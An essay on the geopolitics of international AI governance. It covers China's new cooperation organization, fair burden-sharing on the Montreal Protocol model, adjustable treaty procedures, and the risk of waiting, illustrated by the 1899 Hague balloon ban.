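Powerful countries often write the international rules. Lagardien (2026), in *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI firms*, notes that twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865, when Europeans ruled much of the world. *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*, a Bengali article in Prothom Alo on the geopolitics of AI governance, makes a similar point about the OECD's AI principles. Countries must endorse these principles to join the OECD's AI partnership, although many had no part in drafting them.

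China has used this resentment. It has announced the founding of its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 38 countries, and promises to make AI easier for developing countries to use. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) worry that China will write the standards while the United States stays away, and that Chinese companies will profit. They want the United States to take part. If it doesn't, the world may end up with two sets of rules, and a careless developer could pick the looser one.

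The Montreal Protocol is an example of a fair bargain, in which the countries that had caused the damage cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals first and paid for the others to do so. In an AI agreement, rich members could pay for testing centres in Africa and Asia, share safe models cheaply, and exempt countries without frontier developers from rules that don't concern them. A limit on the most capable systems would cost Kenya very little directly, since no Kenyan company is building one. But Kenya would lose some future benefits, such as better medical software, and would have a reasonable claim to compensation if the countries with most of the profits asked it to wait.

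### Rules that come too early

Critics fear that governments will ban the wrong thing because nobody yet knows which systems are dangerous. This is a serious objection to detailed technical rules, but a much weaker one against requirements to report incidents or admit evaluators, which are useful whichever theory of the danger turns out to be right.

Treaties can also let members adjust the rules as they learn more. The members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten cuts in chemicals it already covers, without each parliament having to ratify the change. They first agreed to halve consumption, then agreed on a full phase-out three years later, once the substitutes looked workable. An AI agreement could have a similar procedure for loosening its limits when safety research catches up, or could expire unless members renew it.

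Waiting also makes agreement harder, because countries give up a technology more readily before they have found a use for it. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed to ban dropping explosives from balloons for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aeroplanes had begun to fly, and France, Germany and Russia would not sign.
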